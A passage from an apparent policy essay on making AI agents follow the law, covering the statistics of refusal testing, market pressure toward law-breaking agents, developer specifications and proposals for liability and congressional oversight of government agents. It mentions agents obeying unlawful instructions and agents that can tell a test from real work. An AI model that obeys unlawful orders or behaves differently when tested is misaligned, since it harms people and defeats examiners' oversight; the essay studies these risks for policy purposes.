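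Even genuine test results would leave a lot of uncertainty. If an agent receives 3,000 unlawful instructions chosen at random and refuses them all, an examiner can be about 95% confident that it would obey fewer than one in 1,000. But if a government's agents received 100,000 unlawful instructions a year, they might still obey up to 100 of them. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million tests, and even those would be weak evidence if the agent could tell a test from real work.

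These limits are a reason to keep people in positions where they can refuse unlawful orders, especially in the army, the police and election offices. An AI agent that refuses 99.9% of such orders would still be a useful addition, because if a plan needed many agents, at least one would probably refuse. That holds only if the agents fail independently, so a government that used one model everywhere would lose much of the benefit.

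Better methods won't spread on their own if customers prefer agents that break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues compare a law-following constraint to a tax on the user's goals. Most people would never hire someone to commit extortion, but many might like an agent that cheated a little on their tax returns. A developer whose agents refused would lose some of those customers to a competitor whose agents complied.

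Developers have taken some steps without being legally required to. OpenAI instructed its models to comply with applicable laws in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how they should behave. Anthropic did not include legal compliance among the absolute limits in its January 2026 constitution for Claude. The following month, Amodei said that all AI models could, in principle, be required to start from certain common rules that override a company's own. Kolt suggests that obeying the law could be one of these rules.

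To make such a rule binding, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that legislators make developers and users liable for agents that break the law, cancel contracts that such agents make, and stop the agents from using large computing facilities. For government work, they would also require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone may use it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the same case for agents with government power, including when officials instruct them to act unlawfully.

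Government contracts are probably the best place to start. Congress could refuse to pay for AI agents that exercise official power until independent examiners had tested them, and it could require the examiners to report to Congress as well as to the agency buying them. It wouldn't have to regulate every private chatbot, and it could raise the standard as testing improved. Agencies might resist, as they have resisted other limits on secret work, but for now Congress can call human officials to testify about the orders they received.
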